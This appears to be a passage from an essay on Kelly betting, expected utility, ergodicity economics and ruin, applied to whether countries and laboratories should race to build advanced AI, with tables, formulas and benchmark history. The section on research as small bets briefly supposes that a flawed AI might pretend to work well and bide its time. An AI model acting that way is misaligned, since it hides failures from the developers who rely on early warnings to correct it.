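A defender of Kelly might answer that people ought to prefer whichever strategy is more likely to leave them better off. Samuelson found two faults in this rule in 1963. It favours a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million, which few people would want. Its rankings can also be circular. Suppose one gamble has a 51% chance of gaining $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100. A second, independent gamble has a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of gaining $100. The rule ranks the first gamble above doing nothing, and doing nothing above the second gamble. But the second gamble turns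 out better than the first about 74% of the time, so the rule also ranks the second above the first.

Merton and Samuelson (1972) rejected another defense of a general rule, that after many bets an investor can choose between strategies using only the mean and variance of log wealth. Those two numbers fully describe the bell curve that the distribution of log wealth approaches as bets accumulate. *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods*, a working paper that they published in a journal two years later, showed that choosing strategies this way involves an illegitimate exchange of limits. Expected utilities calculated from the approximation differ systematically from the true ones.

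If a gambler stakes half their wealth on each flip of Alexander's coin, the bell-curve approximation gives an average wealth about 8 times too high after 100 flips and 64 times too high after 200. The approximation improves in the middle of the distribution as the flips go on, but the average depends heavily on the extremes, where the approximation is poor. Merton and Samuelson found a legitimate use for it when an investor divides a fixed period into ever shorter intervals, which again splits a risk rather than adding more risks.

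Samuelson (1979), in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, repeated his case in words of one syllable. He opened by conceding that the person who maximizes the mean log "will, with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me". He accepted this because he was betting to suit his own taste for risk, not to finish ahead of others.

### How much other people should stake

The best stake for each taste follows from the same kind of calculation that gave the Kelly formula. Write γ for relative risk aversion. As before, p is the probability of winning, b the profit on each dollar staked and f the stake fraction. Expected utility is highest where a slightly larger stake would add as much through a win as it takes away through a loss:

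pb(1 + bf)^(−γ) = (1 − p)(1 − f)^(−γ).

Rearranging gives (1 + bf)/(1 − f) = k, where k = (pb/(1 − p))^(1/γ), and therefore

f = (k − 1)/(k + b).

At γ = 1 this is the Kelly formula. The table applies the general formula to Alexander's coin and to a 50-50 bet that pays a thousand to one.

| Relative risk aversion | Stake on Alexander's coin | Stake on a 50-50 bet paying 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
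| 1/2 | 80% | 99.9% |
| 1 (log utility) | 50% | 49.95% |
| 2 | 27% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 18% | 0.9% |

The larger the prize, the more the optimal stake depends on risk aversion. People with a relative risk aversion above 1 stake less after a big enough increase in the prize, because even a small stake would make them very rich if they win. Anyone who applies the Kelly stake to a bet with an enormous payoff therefore has to be quite sure that log utility is the right utility function.

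Someone who follows a rule suited to another person's preferences can give up a lot. A person with a relative risk aversion of 2 has utility −1/W, where W is wealth. If they start with a wealth of 1 and stake half of it on Alexander's coin, as the Kelly rule advises, the average of 1/W after a flip is 0.75/1.5 + 0.25/0.5 = 1, the same as if they had not bet. The same is true for any number of flips, and of any bet on which the Kelly rule advises staking part of one's wealth and holding the rest in cash. If they stake 27% instead, each flip is worth as much to them as a certain gain of about 7%, and a hundred flips are worth about as much as multiplying their wealth by a thousand for certain.

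Samuelson illustrated his objections with three characters in letters to the finance professor William Ziemba, who discusses them in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016). Tom has square-root utility, Dick has log utility and Harriet has utility −1/W, where W is wealth. They can invest in a stock that is equally likely to quadruple or to fall to a quarter of its price. Tom invests everything, Dick half and Harriet two ninths. If they must invest everything or nothing, Tom invests, Dick is indifferent and Harriet declines, and none of them changes their answer when more periods remain. If Dick persuades Harriet to invest half, the harm to her does not diminish over time.

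### Ziemba's reply

Ziemba, who used Kelly betting in futures markets and at racetracks, considers Samuelson's points theoretically correct. He considers it uncontroversial that maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth is best only for log utility. He also accepts that a Kelly bettor can do very badly over any finite period, however long, and illustrates this with a simulation that he and Donald Hausch published in 1986.

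Ziemba and Hausch simulated an investor who starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% of the stake. The bets range from a 57% chance of doubling the stake to a 19% chance of winning five times the stake, and the Kelly stakes range from 14% to 2.8% of current wealth. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with full Kelly stakes and with half Kelly stakes.

| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
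|---|---|---|
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Median | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Average | $48,135 | $13,069 |
| Highest | $483,883 | $111,770 |
| Runs ending above $500 | 916 | 990 |
| Runs ending above $1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs ending above $50,000 | 302 | 30 |
| Runs ending above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

In one run, the full Kelly bettor lost more than 98% of their money after 700 favourable bets. Ziemba points out that full Kelly also multiplied the starting sum more than a hundredfold in one run out of six. Half Kelly did so in only one run, but it had a 4.6% chance of failing to make money, compared with 13% for full Kelly.

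The table doesn't settle the argument, because people with different utilities can prefer different columns. Someone with log utility prefers full Kelly. To Harriet, the full Kelly series is worth exactly the $1,000 she started with, even though its median is $17,269, while half Kelly is worth about as much as a certain $4,000.

Ziemba does dispute whether the long run can justify the rule on its own. He cites Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, who thought it fair to say that the Kelly investor does better in the long run, because that investor eventually takes a permanent lead. Markowitz conceded that this did not oblige an investor with a finite life to use the Kelly strategy. He thought the dispute depends on what one holds constant as the series gets longer. The Kelly strategy is best in the limit if that is the utility function for the growth rate, but if it is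 the utility function for final wealth, the strategy doesn't even approach the best result for people like Tom and Harriet.

Samuelson had called a criterion of this second type arbitrary, and it has an odd consequence. Growing 1% faster per flip makes a gambler 2.7 times richer after 100 flips and about 21,000 times richer after 1,000, but someone whose utility depends only on the growth rate has to value the two improvements equally. With a single bet, the growth rate is another way of stating final wealth, so Markowitz's distinction disappears and the gambler again has to choose a utility for wealth.

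### What follows for a single bet

Neither side claims that the long-run theorems determine the right stake for one bet. Ziemba recommends the Kelly rule for long series of similar investments and warns that it is very risky in the short term. His best example is the Medallion hedge fund, which makes thousands of trades lasting a few seconds each. Samuelson would have people choose the option with the highest expected utility for them, whether they face one bet or a thousand.

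The 1963 theorem does bear on an AI race. Suppose that a government maximizes expected utility and would refuse a single gamble on advanced AI, whatever position earlier gambles might have left it in. It would then refuse a series of such gambles, even if promised that the gains would average out. Whelan's results also show that a gamble that is acceptable once can become unacceptable when repeated. That could be a reason to worry about Alexander's world that makes ten bets on AI, but it is not a reason to refuse a bet that will be made only once.

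Whether to take a single all-or-nothing bet then depends on the bettor's utility function. Anyone with constant relative risk aversion above 1 should refuse Alexander's 50-50 bet on AI at any prize, as should the planner with log utility. Tom, who has square-root utility, should accept if success would leave the world more than four times as wealthy.

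## Ergodicity and ruin

The physicist Ole Peters argues that a bettor doesn't need a utility function. In his view, the logarithm in the Kelly rule comes from how wealth grows over time, not from personal taste for risk. If he is right, Samuelson was wrong to let Tom and Harriet choose their stakes by their own utilities, and a person's taste for risk does not justify breaking the rule against staking everything.

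Peters's argument in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019) depends on ergodicity, a concept from the physics of gases. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time on one path equals its average over all possible paths. Peters gives the example of a fair coin that adds 50% to a player's wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. Average wealth over all possible paths grows by 5% a toss. But a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who keeps tossing loses about 5% a toss in the long run. After 100 tosses, $1,000 has become about $131,500 on average and about $5 in the typical case. Wealth in this game is therefore not ergodic, and Peters thinks economists went wrong by using its average to advise individuals, who live through only one path.

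The player in this example must expose all their wealth to every toss. If they could choose how much to expose, the Kelly stake would be a quarter of their wealth. In the long run, their wealth would grow by about 0.6% a toss at that stake and shrink at any stake above a half. Exposing all of it is therefore overbetting, which Kelly's formula already covers.

*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) compares two ways of repeating the same bet on a coin toss. In the first, a player starts with a dollar and wins 50 cents or loses 40 on every toss, whatever their current wealth. Their wealth grows by 5 cents a toss both on average and over time, so they should play. In the second, the player wins 50% or loses 40% of their current wealth on each toss, and should not play. Peters and Gell-Mann conclude that nobody can evaluate a gamble without knowing how it repeats. When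 gains add up, as they did for Kelly's gambler who could bet only a dollar a week, the relevant measure is the average change in wealth. When gains compound, it is the average change in the logarithm of wealth.

Peters had already applied this reasoning to Bernoulli's coin game in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (Peters, 2010). He calculated how fast a player's wealth would grow if they kept buying tickets, and arrived at the formula for the expected change in log utility without assuming anything about preferences. He warns against treating this as a justification for log utility, because he does not regard the logarithm as a utility. Bernoulli had found a square root equally acceptable, but a square root does not give the growth rate of compounding wealth. In the 2019 paper, Peters adds that bold and cautious people may differ more in circumstances than in character,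 since anyone maximizing growth will look bold when gains are additive and cautious when they compound.

### Choosing the growth rate

Ergodicity alone does not single out the logarithm. Peters and Gell-Mann call a quantity ergodic if its expected value stays constant and its average over time converges to that value with probability one. On Peters's coin, the change in the logarithm of wealth meets this definition, and its average of about −0.053 counts against playing. The percentage change in wealth also meets it. Its expected value is 5% on every toss, and the simple average of a player's percentage gains and losses converges to 5%, which counts in favour of playing. The square root of the factor by which wealth changes on each toss is ergodic as well, so Tom could also cite an ergodic quantity.

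Preferring the logarithm requires the further assumption that the aim is to maximize long-run compound growth. That is a reasonable aim for many people, but Samuelson said they need not share it. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (Price and Connaughton, 2023), which is sympathetic to Peters's approach, describes growth maximization as expected utility maximization with a known utility function. Price and Connaughton see its advantage as giving a reason for choosing that function. But the reason is Kelly and Breiman's guarantee of finishing ahead, which requires an endless series of bets.

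The economist Alexis Akira Toda shows the overlap with a portfolio problem. An investor divides money between a safe asset that returns r and a risky one with expected return μ and volatility σ, and rebalances continuously. The growth rule puts the fraction (μ − r)/σ² into the risky asset. Expected utility theory gives (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ is the investor's relative risk aversion, so the two agree when γ = 1. If stocks are expected to return 6 percentage points more than cash and have a volatility of 20%, every investor following the growth rule would borrow to hold 150% of their wealth in stocks. Under expected utility theory, an investor with a relative risk aversion of 3 would hold 50%.

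Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, concedes that people who reject expected utility theory won't be troubled that growth-rate optimization agrees with only one utility function. He objects instead that Peters's programme has produced few testable implications. He describes a person who lives through youth, middle age and retirement, earns an income, and must decide how much to spend and how to invest the rest. Toda says a first-year doctoral student could set this problem up in standard economics, but he doubts that growth-rate optimization can solve it. The word "pseudoscience" seems too strong, since he accepts that the portfolio rule is testable. But his example shows a gap in the growth-rate approach, because people want to spend money along the way, and no growth rate determines how much spending today is worth giving up for more wealth later.

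*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) argues that Peters misunderstands expected utility. Peters complains that averaging over outcomes treats a person as if they could share winnings with copies of themselves in parallel universes. Doctor and colleagues reply that nobody has to receive the average. Any decision under uncertainty involves weighing outcomes that may never happen, and expected utility theory applies even to one person deciding once.

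They also give an example in which the growth rule leads to an absurd choice. A person with $10,000 must choose one of two processes and go through three rounds of it. The first divides their wealth by 1,000 every round, for certain, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. Each round of the second has a 99.99% chance of multiplying their wealth by ten and a 0.01% chance of multiplying it by 10^−200,000, which is effectively ruin. The second process gives them a better than 99.9% chance of finishing with $10 million. But in powers of ten, the average growth rate is −3 a round for the first process and about −19 for the second, so under the growth rule they should choose the first.

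Peters could answer that three rounds are too few. Over tens of thousands of rounds, the second process, like the first, would almost certainly destroy the person's fortune. But Peters would then be conceding that the growth rate can be a bad guide to a short series, and a single decisive race has only one round.

### A single toss, according to Peters

One of Peters's responses to bets that happen only once is to doubt that they exist. In the St. Petersburg paper, he asks whether the decision-maker dies immediately afterwards. Peters and Gell-Mann observe that someone who bets their house and loses cannot bet it again, so any gamble affects what the gambler can do later. They allow that a coin-toss bet would be a true one-shot gamble if the player dropped dead afterwards and didn't believe in an afterlife, but say that their methods "are not developed for such a-typical cases". The AI race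 would be this kind of gamble for humanity if it ended in a catastrophe that killed everyone, but not if humanity won. People would live on after a win, which is a good reason to care about the race's lasting effects, including any on growth, but this doesn't provide the repeated rounds needed for actual growth to approach the calculated rate.

The other response derives the logarithm from a single round. Peters divides the round into a large number q of short intervals and lets each possible result act during a share of them equal to its probability. If a result would multiply wealth by r over the whole round, it multiplies wealth by r^(1/q) in one interval. As q grows, the sum of the small proportional changes r^(1/q) − 1 approaches the expected logarithm of r. For the 2019 coin, wealth grows at the rate for heads during half the toss and shrinks at the rate for tails during the other half,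 so the player ends with √1.5 × √0.6, or about 95%, of their starting wealth.

In a real toss the player ends with 150% or 60%, never 95%. The 95% would apply only if luck evened out within the round, which cannot happen in a single bet. Applying the same calculation to Roussel and colleagues' 15% risk would mean treating a country as if it spent 15% of the race in catastrophe and the rest of it safe.

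### Experiments on people's choices

A group in Copenhagen led by the neuroscientist Oliver Hulme tested whether people's choices depend on how repeated gambles change their wealth. As Peters describes the experiment, the same people made 312 choices in each of two environments, starting with about $150 each time. In one, the gambles were for fixed sums, such as winning $40 or losing $30 on a coin toss. In the other, they were for proportions of current wealth, such as gaining 100% or losing 70%. Peters thought that a change in people's choices between environments would support his theory and falsify expected utility theory, which he takes to predict the same utility function in both.

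People were indeed more cautious in the second environment, but Doctor and colleagues, who examined an early version of the study, thought this had other explanations. The experimenters carried out only 10 of the 312 choices, picked at random, and paid participants the final result. They also replaced sequences that ended outside a range from zero to about $560. So the gambles did not fully add or compound, and the analysis wrongly treated each choice as if it were the only one. Compound results are also harder to work out, and people tend to be more cautious when they are unsure of the odds. Besides, economists have known for decades that people often violate expected utility theory, so another violation would not have shown that Peters is right.

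Inferring a utility function from choices is difficult even under ideal conditions. Price and Connaughton simulated agents that differed only in their utility functions and repeatedly chose between a safe option and a risky one. As the agents grew richer, their preferences became harder to distinguish, because at high enough wealth they all made the same decisions.

Even a flawless experiment could show only how people choose. Participants who maximized growth over hundreds of small gambles might do so because it works well there, and might sensibly choose differently when facing a single enormous one. An experiment that pays at most a few hundred dollars also couldn't show much about how a government should weigh the loss of everything.

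### Zero as an absorbing state

Peters's coin cannot bankrupt anyone, since even a long run of tails leaves the player with something. If one possible result multiplies wealth by zero, the player may reach zero and then has nothing left to bet, which makes zero an absorbing state, one the player can never leave. The logarithm of wealth falls to minus infinity at zero, and Peters and Gell-Mann think this correctly represents the permanence of the loss. Peters therefore advises against any gamble with a non-zero chance of bankruptcy.

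The rule is much more permissive about losses that stop just short of zero. The mathematician Karl Menger invented a version of the St. Petersburg game whose prizes grow so fast that even their expected logarithm is infinite. Under Peters's criterion, the player should buy a ticket at any price that cannot bankrupt them, even if they might be left with almost nothing. Peters defends this by arguing that the player can keep buying equivalent tickets and will recover in time. He says his solution does not apply if the player cannot keep buying them.

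Suppose a gamble has an even chance of multiplying a civilization's wealth by ten million and an even chance of reducing it to a millionth. Under the growth-optimal rule, the gamble is worth taking because the expected logarithm of wealth rises. If wealth stands for population, the bad outcome leaves about 8,000 people alive, and the civilization might not recover. If the bad outcome left no one alive, no prize would make the gamble worth taking under the rule. Extinction is certainly worse than near-extinction, but it is hard to believe that the survival of 8,000 people makes the difference between a gamble worth taking and one that no prize could justify.

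Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, holds that cost-benefit analysis should not be used for problems of ruin. He and his co-authors made this the basis of a precautionary principle in 2014. Small risks of ruin add up, so a 1% risk each year becomes a 63% risk over a century, and ruin wipes out whatever the earlier years gained. They reserved the principle for harm that could spread everywhere and be irreversible, and so applied it to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power. Alexander distinguishes AI from nuclear power in much the same way. But this arithmetic applies only to repeated risks. A 1% risk taken once is still 1%, and someone who wants to avoid it whatever the benefits has to explain why 1% is too much.

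Some effective altruists have used ergodicity to argue for caution about the long-term future. They propose using expected value for single gambles and for those whose results add up, but looking at growth over time when gambles repeat and compound. Tyler Cowen had asked the philosopher William MacAskill about a button with a 90% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 10% chance of ending it, to be pressed 200 times. In a simulation of 500 worlds, the last one perished after 59 presses. The proposal would let people who value every life equally refuse Cowen's game without adopting a utility function that gives additional lives less weight. It might also restrain a funder who repeatedly pays laboratories to create dangerous viruses in the hope of developing vaccines in advance, since each grant might look worthwhile on average while the risk of a leak accumulates.

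Critics answered that a risk-neutral person should want to play all 200 rounds, just as a risk-neutral gambler stakes everything on every toss of Alexander's coin. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to give up risk neutrality that does not depend on repetition. A person with square-root utility would refuse even a single press of a button with a 51% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 49% chance of ending it, because the expected utility of pressing is 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, which is less than the utility of 1 they already have.

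The proposal also makes the decision depend on how one describes the gamble. Two tosses of Peters's coin are equivalent to a single gamble with a 25% chance of losing 64%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of gaining 125%. The proposal would have us refuse the two compounding tosses but accept the equivalent single gamble, because its average gain is about 10%. It would also apply expected value to a decisive AI race that happens once, and so would have humanity accept a 49% risk of extinction for a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world.

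Extinction would also be a special case if it destroyed an infinite future, because no finite benefit could then make up for the risk. But giving future people equal weight does not by itself make the expected value of the future infinite. If the world produces the same value every year and faces a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the expected value of its future is that of about 1,000 years. For the expected value to be infinite, annual value would have to grow exponentially, at least as fast as the risk reduces the chance of survival. Even a civilization that spread through space at the speed of light would expand only with the cube of time. If the expected loss from extinction is finite, it can be compared with other losses, even if it is enormous.

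### When every option risks ruin

As with Alexander's vaccination, any chance of ending with nothing makes the expected logarithm of wealth minus infinity. The Kelly rule therefore cannot rank a 1% risk of ruin against a 50% risk, however large the prizes. The status quo has the same expected value, since a pandemic or an asteroid could still destroy a civilization that never builds advanced AI. So the rule forbids every option and gives a planner no way to tell which is least bad. Repeating the gambles does not help rank them, because any constant risk eventually leads to ruin with probability one. Ruin takes 100 rounds on average at a 1% risk and two rounds at 50%. That difference obviously matters, but the long-run growth rate is minus infinity for both.

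The simplest repair is to compare the chances of survival and consider growth only to break ties. This correctly ranks a 1% risk of ruin above a 50% risk. But real options almost never carry exactly the same risk, so growth would hardly ever count, and the rule would no longer balance gains against losses as the Kelly rule does. A planner would have to give up any benefit, however large, to reduce the risk by one in a trillion, and Alexander could not defend the first vaccination.

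Survival also has to be measured over some period. Suppose that building AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 10% but reduces all later risk from 0.1% a year to 0.01%. Over a century, the chance of survival is about 89% with AI and 90% without it. Over a thousand years, it is about 81% with AI and 37% without it. The planner who counts only survival would therefore refuse to build AI when looking a century ahead, but would build it when looking a thousand years ahead.

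A planner could also set a limit on the probability of ruin and maximize the expected logarithm among the outcomes in which ruin does not happen. Without the limit, staking everything on Alexander's coin would look ideal, because everyone who avoids ruin has doubled their money. But the mathematics of growth doesn't determine whether the limit should be 1% or 10%, and if the probability of ruin under the status quo exceeds the limit, the planner again has no way to choose.

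The planner could instead give ruin a finite value. One way is to keep log utility but treat ruin as if it left some tiny fraction of present wealth. Writing p for the probability of ruin, ε for that fraction and G for the factor by which success multiplies wealth, a gamble beats a riskless status quo if

(1 − p) ln G + p ln ε > 0, or G > (1/ε)^(p/(1 − p)).

Another way is to use a utility function that is already finite at zero, such as Tom's square root. The table gives the factor by which success must multiply wealth for the gamble to be worth taking.

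| How ruin is valued | 1% risk of ruin | 10% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility, as a thousandth of present wealth | 1.07 | 2.2 | 1,000 |
| Log utility, as a millionth | 1.15 | 4.6 | 1 million |
| Log utility, as a trillionth | 1.32 | 22 | 1 trillion |
| Square-root utility, as zero | 1.02 | 1.23 | 4 |

In every row, a 1% risk ranks above a 50% risk, and the planner can now compare a race with a status quo that carries risks of its own. But the absolute prohibition is gone, because a large enough gain would justify any risk of ruin short of certainty. At a 10% risk, the required gain is not very large and depends only moderately on the value given to ruin. A planner with log utility who counts extinction as losing all but a millionth of the world's wealth would accept a 10% chance of it in exchange for becoming five times richer.

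## Whether an AI race is one bet or many

Alexander compared worlds that try ten technologies each. One of his readers objected that people who fear AI usually describe it as unlike any other technology, so it is unclear where ten such bets would come from. How much the number of bets matters depends on what happens after the race. The race could be a last bet, after which no decision matters. It could be an entry bet, which happens once but determines how a country or a civilization grows for centuries. Or it could be one round among many, in which the losers keep enough to compete in the next.

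Someone making a last bet only has to judge how good or bad each outcome is. The same reader imagined a gambler on their last night in Las Vegas who must buy a $2,000 plane ticket or face a 99% chance that local gangsters will murder them. If the gambler has $1,000 and one flip of Alexander's coin left, they should stake all of it, because staking half could not pay for the ticket. An AI race would be a last bet only if every result were equally final, for example if the winner immediately took control of all the resources anyone could ever use. If people live on and their wealth keeps growing, the race is at most an entry bet.

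### One bet followed by long growth

Suppose that a race multiplies a country's wealth by x, and that the country then grows at a continuously compounded rate g for N years, whatever the result. Its average growth rate over the whole period is

g + (ln x)/N.

For any x above zero, (ln x)/N tends to zero as N grows. If the country loses 90% of its wealth, ln x is −2.3, which lowers its average growth by 2.3 percentage points a year over a century, 0.23 points over a thousand years and 0.023 points over ten thousand. Yet the country is always a tenth as rich as it would have been without the loss, and at 3% growth it needs 77 years to get back to where it started.

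A rule that ranks policies only by long-run growth therefore gives the loss no weight. It would also give no weight to a loss of 99.9999% or a tenfold gain, because only the loss of everything changes the long-run rate. A planner with log utility does care about the loss, because it lowers the logarithm of final wealth by 2.3 however many years follow. But that reason comes from the planner's utility function, and Kelly's result about faster long-run growth adds nothing to it.

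A finite loss starts to matter to the growth rule if it also changes how fast the country grows afterwards. The following figures are only an illustration. Suppose that the winner of a race grows at 10% a year forever and the loser at 2%. A country could instead take a guaranteed share, meaning a secured part of the gains from AI in place of a chance at nearly all of them, and grow at 7%. If it races and wins with probability p, its expected growth in percent is

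10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p.

The expected share from racing exceeds the guaranteed 7% when p, the chance of winning, is above 62.5%. A country with an even chance of winning expects only 6% from racing, so it should take the guaranteed share.

But a country that races never grows at its expected rate in this example. With a 62.5% chance of winning, its expected growth rate is 7% a year, but it gets either 10% or 2% and keeps that rate. After a century, the winner is 20 times richer than if it had taken the guaranteed share, and the loser is 148 times poorer. Luck evens out over later flips in Alexander's casino, but here the result of the race sets the growth rate for every later year. Growth is therefore not ergodic, and Peters's reason for using its expected value does not apply.

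Anyone who still wants to maximize expected growth is in effect choosing log utility. People with other utility functions should require different odds, which depend on how far ahead they look. The table gives the chance of winning that makes racing as good as taking the guaranteed share, assuming only wealth at the end of the period counts.

| Relative risk aversion | 10 years ahead | 50 years ahead | 100 years ahead |
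|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 53% | 21% | 5% |
| 1 (log utility) | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 71% | 94% | 99.4% |

A longer future makes the risk-neutral planner bolder, because the winner's wealth eventually far exceeds everything else, but it makes the planner with a relative risk aversion of 2 more cautious, because the loser keeps falling further behind. The argument that a vast future is at stake can therefore support either choice.

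The example also assumes that the loser's growth rate never catches up. If the loser grows at 2% for 20 years and then at 10% like the winner, it ends up with about a fifth of the winner's wealth and stays at that fraction. The loss is large but finite, and both have the same long-run growth rate. Under the growth rule, a race between countries is therefore decisive only if losing permanently slows the loser's growth or leaves it nothing to grow from.

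### Research as many small bets

Several of Alexander's readers denied that AI is a single bet. One argued that the chess program Stockfish, ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion were separate bets. In this reader's view, the Kelly rule recommends doing some research, then betting more after good results and less after bad ones. Another reader turned Alexander's accusation around, arguing that refusing to pursue a technology at all is the real 100% bet, because developers can pursue it to different degrees and study its dangers as they go.

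Kelly gamblers do adjust their bets in this way, but they change only the dollar amount and keep staking the same fraction of their bankroll. In AI development, the fraction may rise as well. If Stockfish had failed, its developers would have lost some time. But if a sufficiently capable system could destroy civilization, then at some point the next project puts everything at stake, even if it is only a small advance on the last one. A third reader said that no AI so far had come anywhere near destroying the world, and that the time to worry about betting too much is when the pot is much larger. This reader accepted that the stakes can grow but didn't explain how anyone would recognize when that time had come.

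Proceeding in small steps is safer if early failures are survivable and developers respond to them. A hypothetical project with ten steps, each with a 1% chance of going wrong, carries a 9.6% risk of catastrophe if every failure is fatal. If 80% of failures are survivable accidents and the developers stop for good at the first one, the risk falls to 1.9%. But the accidents might not come first. Alexander's essay suggests that a flawed AI might pretend to work well and bide its time, in which case dividing the project into steps would provide no warning.

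The developers must also be able to stop. Another of Alexander's readers pointed out that a gambler can always leave the casino, whereas a researcher who quits AI may leave it to less sensible and less scrupulous people. Small bets let a civilization control its total stake only if someone can limit the combined bets of all developers.

### Several laboratories with one bankroll

Participants in an online forum discussed whether separate gambles by AI laboratories add up to more or less risk than one coordinated gamble. One argued that when a company's employees each take independent risks, their gains and losses partly cancel out, so the company must coordinate them if it wants to take one big gamble. Another replied that poor coordination makes AI riskier, because somebody will launch an attempt quickly and everyone will probably lose if it fails.

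The first participant then described a gamble with a 90% chance of losing control of the AI and a 10% chance of gaining the tools for a "pivotal act", an action that would stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. If many laboratories made similar independent gambles at the same time, at least one would almost certainly lose control. With five laboratories, the chance that all succeed is 1 in 100,000.

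When each laboratory's risk is lower, coordination makes a bigger difference. If five laboratories each run an independent 10% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 41%, compared with 10% for a single joint project. An investor who owns shares in five companies is safer when their fortunes are independent, because one company's failure loses only the money invested in it. Laboratories that could each destroy civilization all stake the same bankroll, so independence increases the total risk. If they all use the same methods and would fail for the same reason, the total risk could be close to 10%.

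The order of the gambles matters too. If one laboratory succeeded first and could safely stop the others, civilization would face only the risk that this laboratory took. People who want a careful developer to win the race rely on an argument like this. But if racing makes the leader less careful, the risk it adds may be greater than the risk it prevents by stopping the others.

### How often the lead has changed

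So far, competition between AI companies looks like a series of rounds. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to hold the lead between then and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

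The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times. That overstates the turnover between companies, because many of these models replaced an earlier one from the same company. In Epoch AI's table of scores, ordered by release date, the lead passes between companies nine times over the same period. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held it. OpenAI lost it five times and regained it within three months the first four times, so it led for about 80% of the period. The fifth loss, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026, depends on a difference of less than one point, well within the margin of error.

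Companies that fell further behind have also recovered some ground. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the model scored about 12 points below the leading model, and the leaders had passed its score almost seven months earlier. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark was 6 points behind, and the leaders had passed its score less than five months earlier. Meta has not led the index, but a bad round did not remove it from the competition.

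The record is less reassuring for countries than for companies, because every leading model came from an American company. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model about a month after an American model had first scored higher. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a little over four months after American models had passed its score. These are only two comparisons, but they give no sign that China is closing the gap.

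Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found a similar delay for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January 2026, compared with three months in Epoch's October 2025 analysis. A competitor that loses its own models could therefore start again with free ones a few months behind the leaders. But this fallback would be less valuable if progress sped up. If progress became ten times faster, a four-month delay would equal as much progress as 40 months do now.

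The rounds also compound to some extent, as Kelly's bets do. A company with a better model can earn more revenue and buy more computing power for its next one. Repeated small losses could therefore push a company out of the competition even if no single race is decisive. But a company can't choose what fraction of its money to stake as freely as a gambler can, because training a competitive model may require a large minimum investment.

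This history cannot rule out a future decisive round. Such a round would have ended the series, so the record could only contain indecisive ones. The index also compares models by release date, so it would miss any longer lead a company held with an unreleased model.

A long series of rounds does not reduce the risk of catastrophe either. If each of the 17 leading models had carried an independent 1% chance of destroying civilization, the combined risk would have been about 16%. Competitors may be able to lose one round and continue to the next, but each new model is also a bet that everyone might lose permanently.

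### When a lead might become final

The main reason to expect a decisive round is that AI could speed up AI research, so that whoever is ahead also improves fastest. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that this could turn a temporary lead into "a durable advantage". An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further, claiming that the period in which the winner of a race to human-level AI has the technology to itself is "near infinity for the winner and fatal for the loser". The article assumes this finality and argues from it that Washington and Beijing will race even if they know the technology is unsafe.

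Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, supply a model that makes the premise easier to examine. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. Let s be the percentage by which the pace of improvement in A rises when A itself rises by 1%, with the number of researchers and computers held fixed. The figure s includes the help that better models give to research, as well as the effect of past discoveries on how easy it is to make new ones. If s is constant, the growth rate of A is proportional to

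A^(s − 1).

When s is below 1, growth slows as A rises, because the difficulty of finding new ideas increases faster than AI's ability to find them. When s is above 1, growth speeds up without more people or computers, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee this acceleration, because the automated researchers might still run into diminishing returns.

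Suppose two laboratories have equal resources and do not share discoveries, and one has twice the algorithmic efficiency of the other. Under the same formula, if s is 0.5, the leader's efficiency grows only 71% as fast as its rival's, so the gap narrows. If s is 1.5, it grows 41% faster, so the gap widens. In that case, a lost round keeps affecting the long-run growth rate instead of fading from it as a one-off loss would, because the winner and the loser grow at different speeds, as in the example of 10% and 2%. The rival could still catch up by copying the leader's discoveries or by spending more on research.

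Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on Epoch's capability index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on AI engineers' reported gains, they estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software on their own. So the feedback is roughly three fifths as strong as the threshold requires, but it appears to be getting stronger.

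Two members of the team, writing for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates advanced AI systems, call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They do not think the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks is overwhelming, and they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, one of the competitors, also leaves the question open. It says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without human help, and that AI with this ability is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

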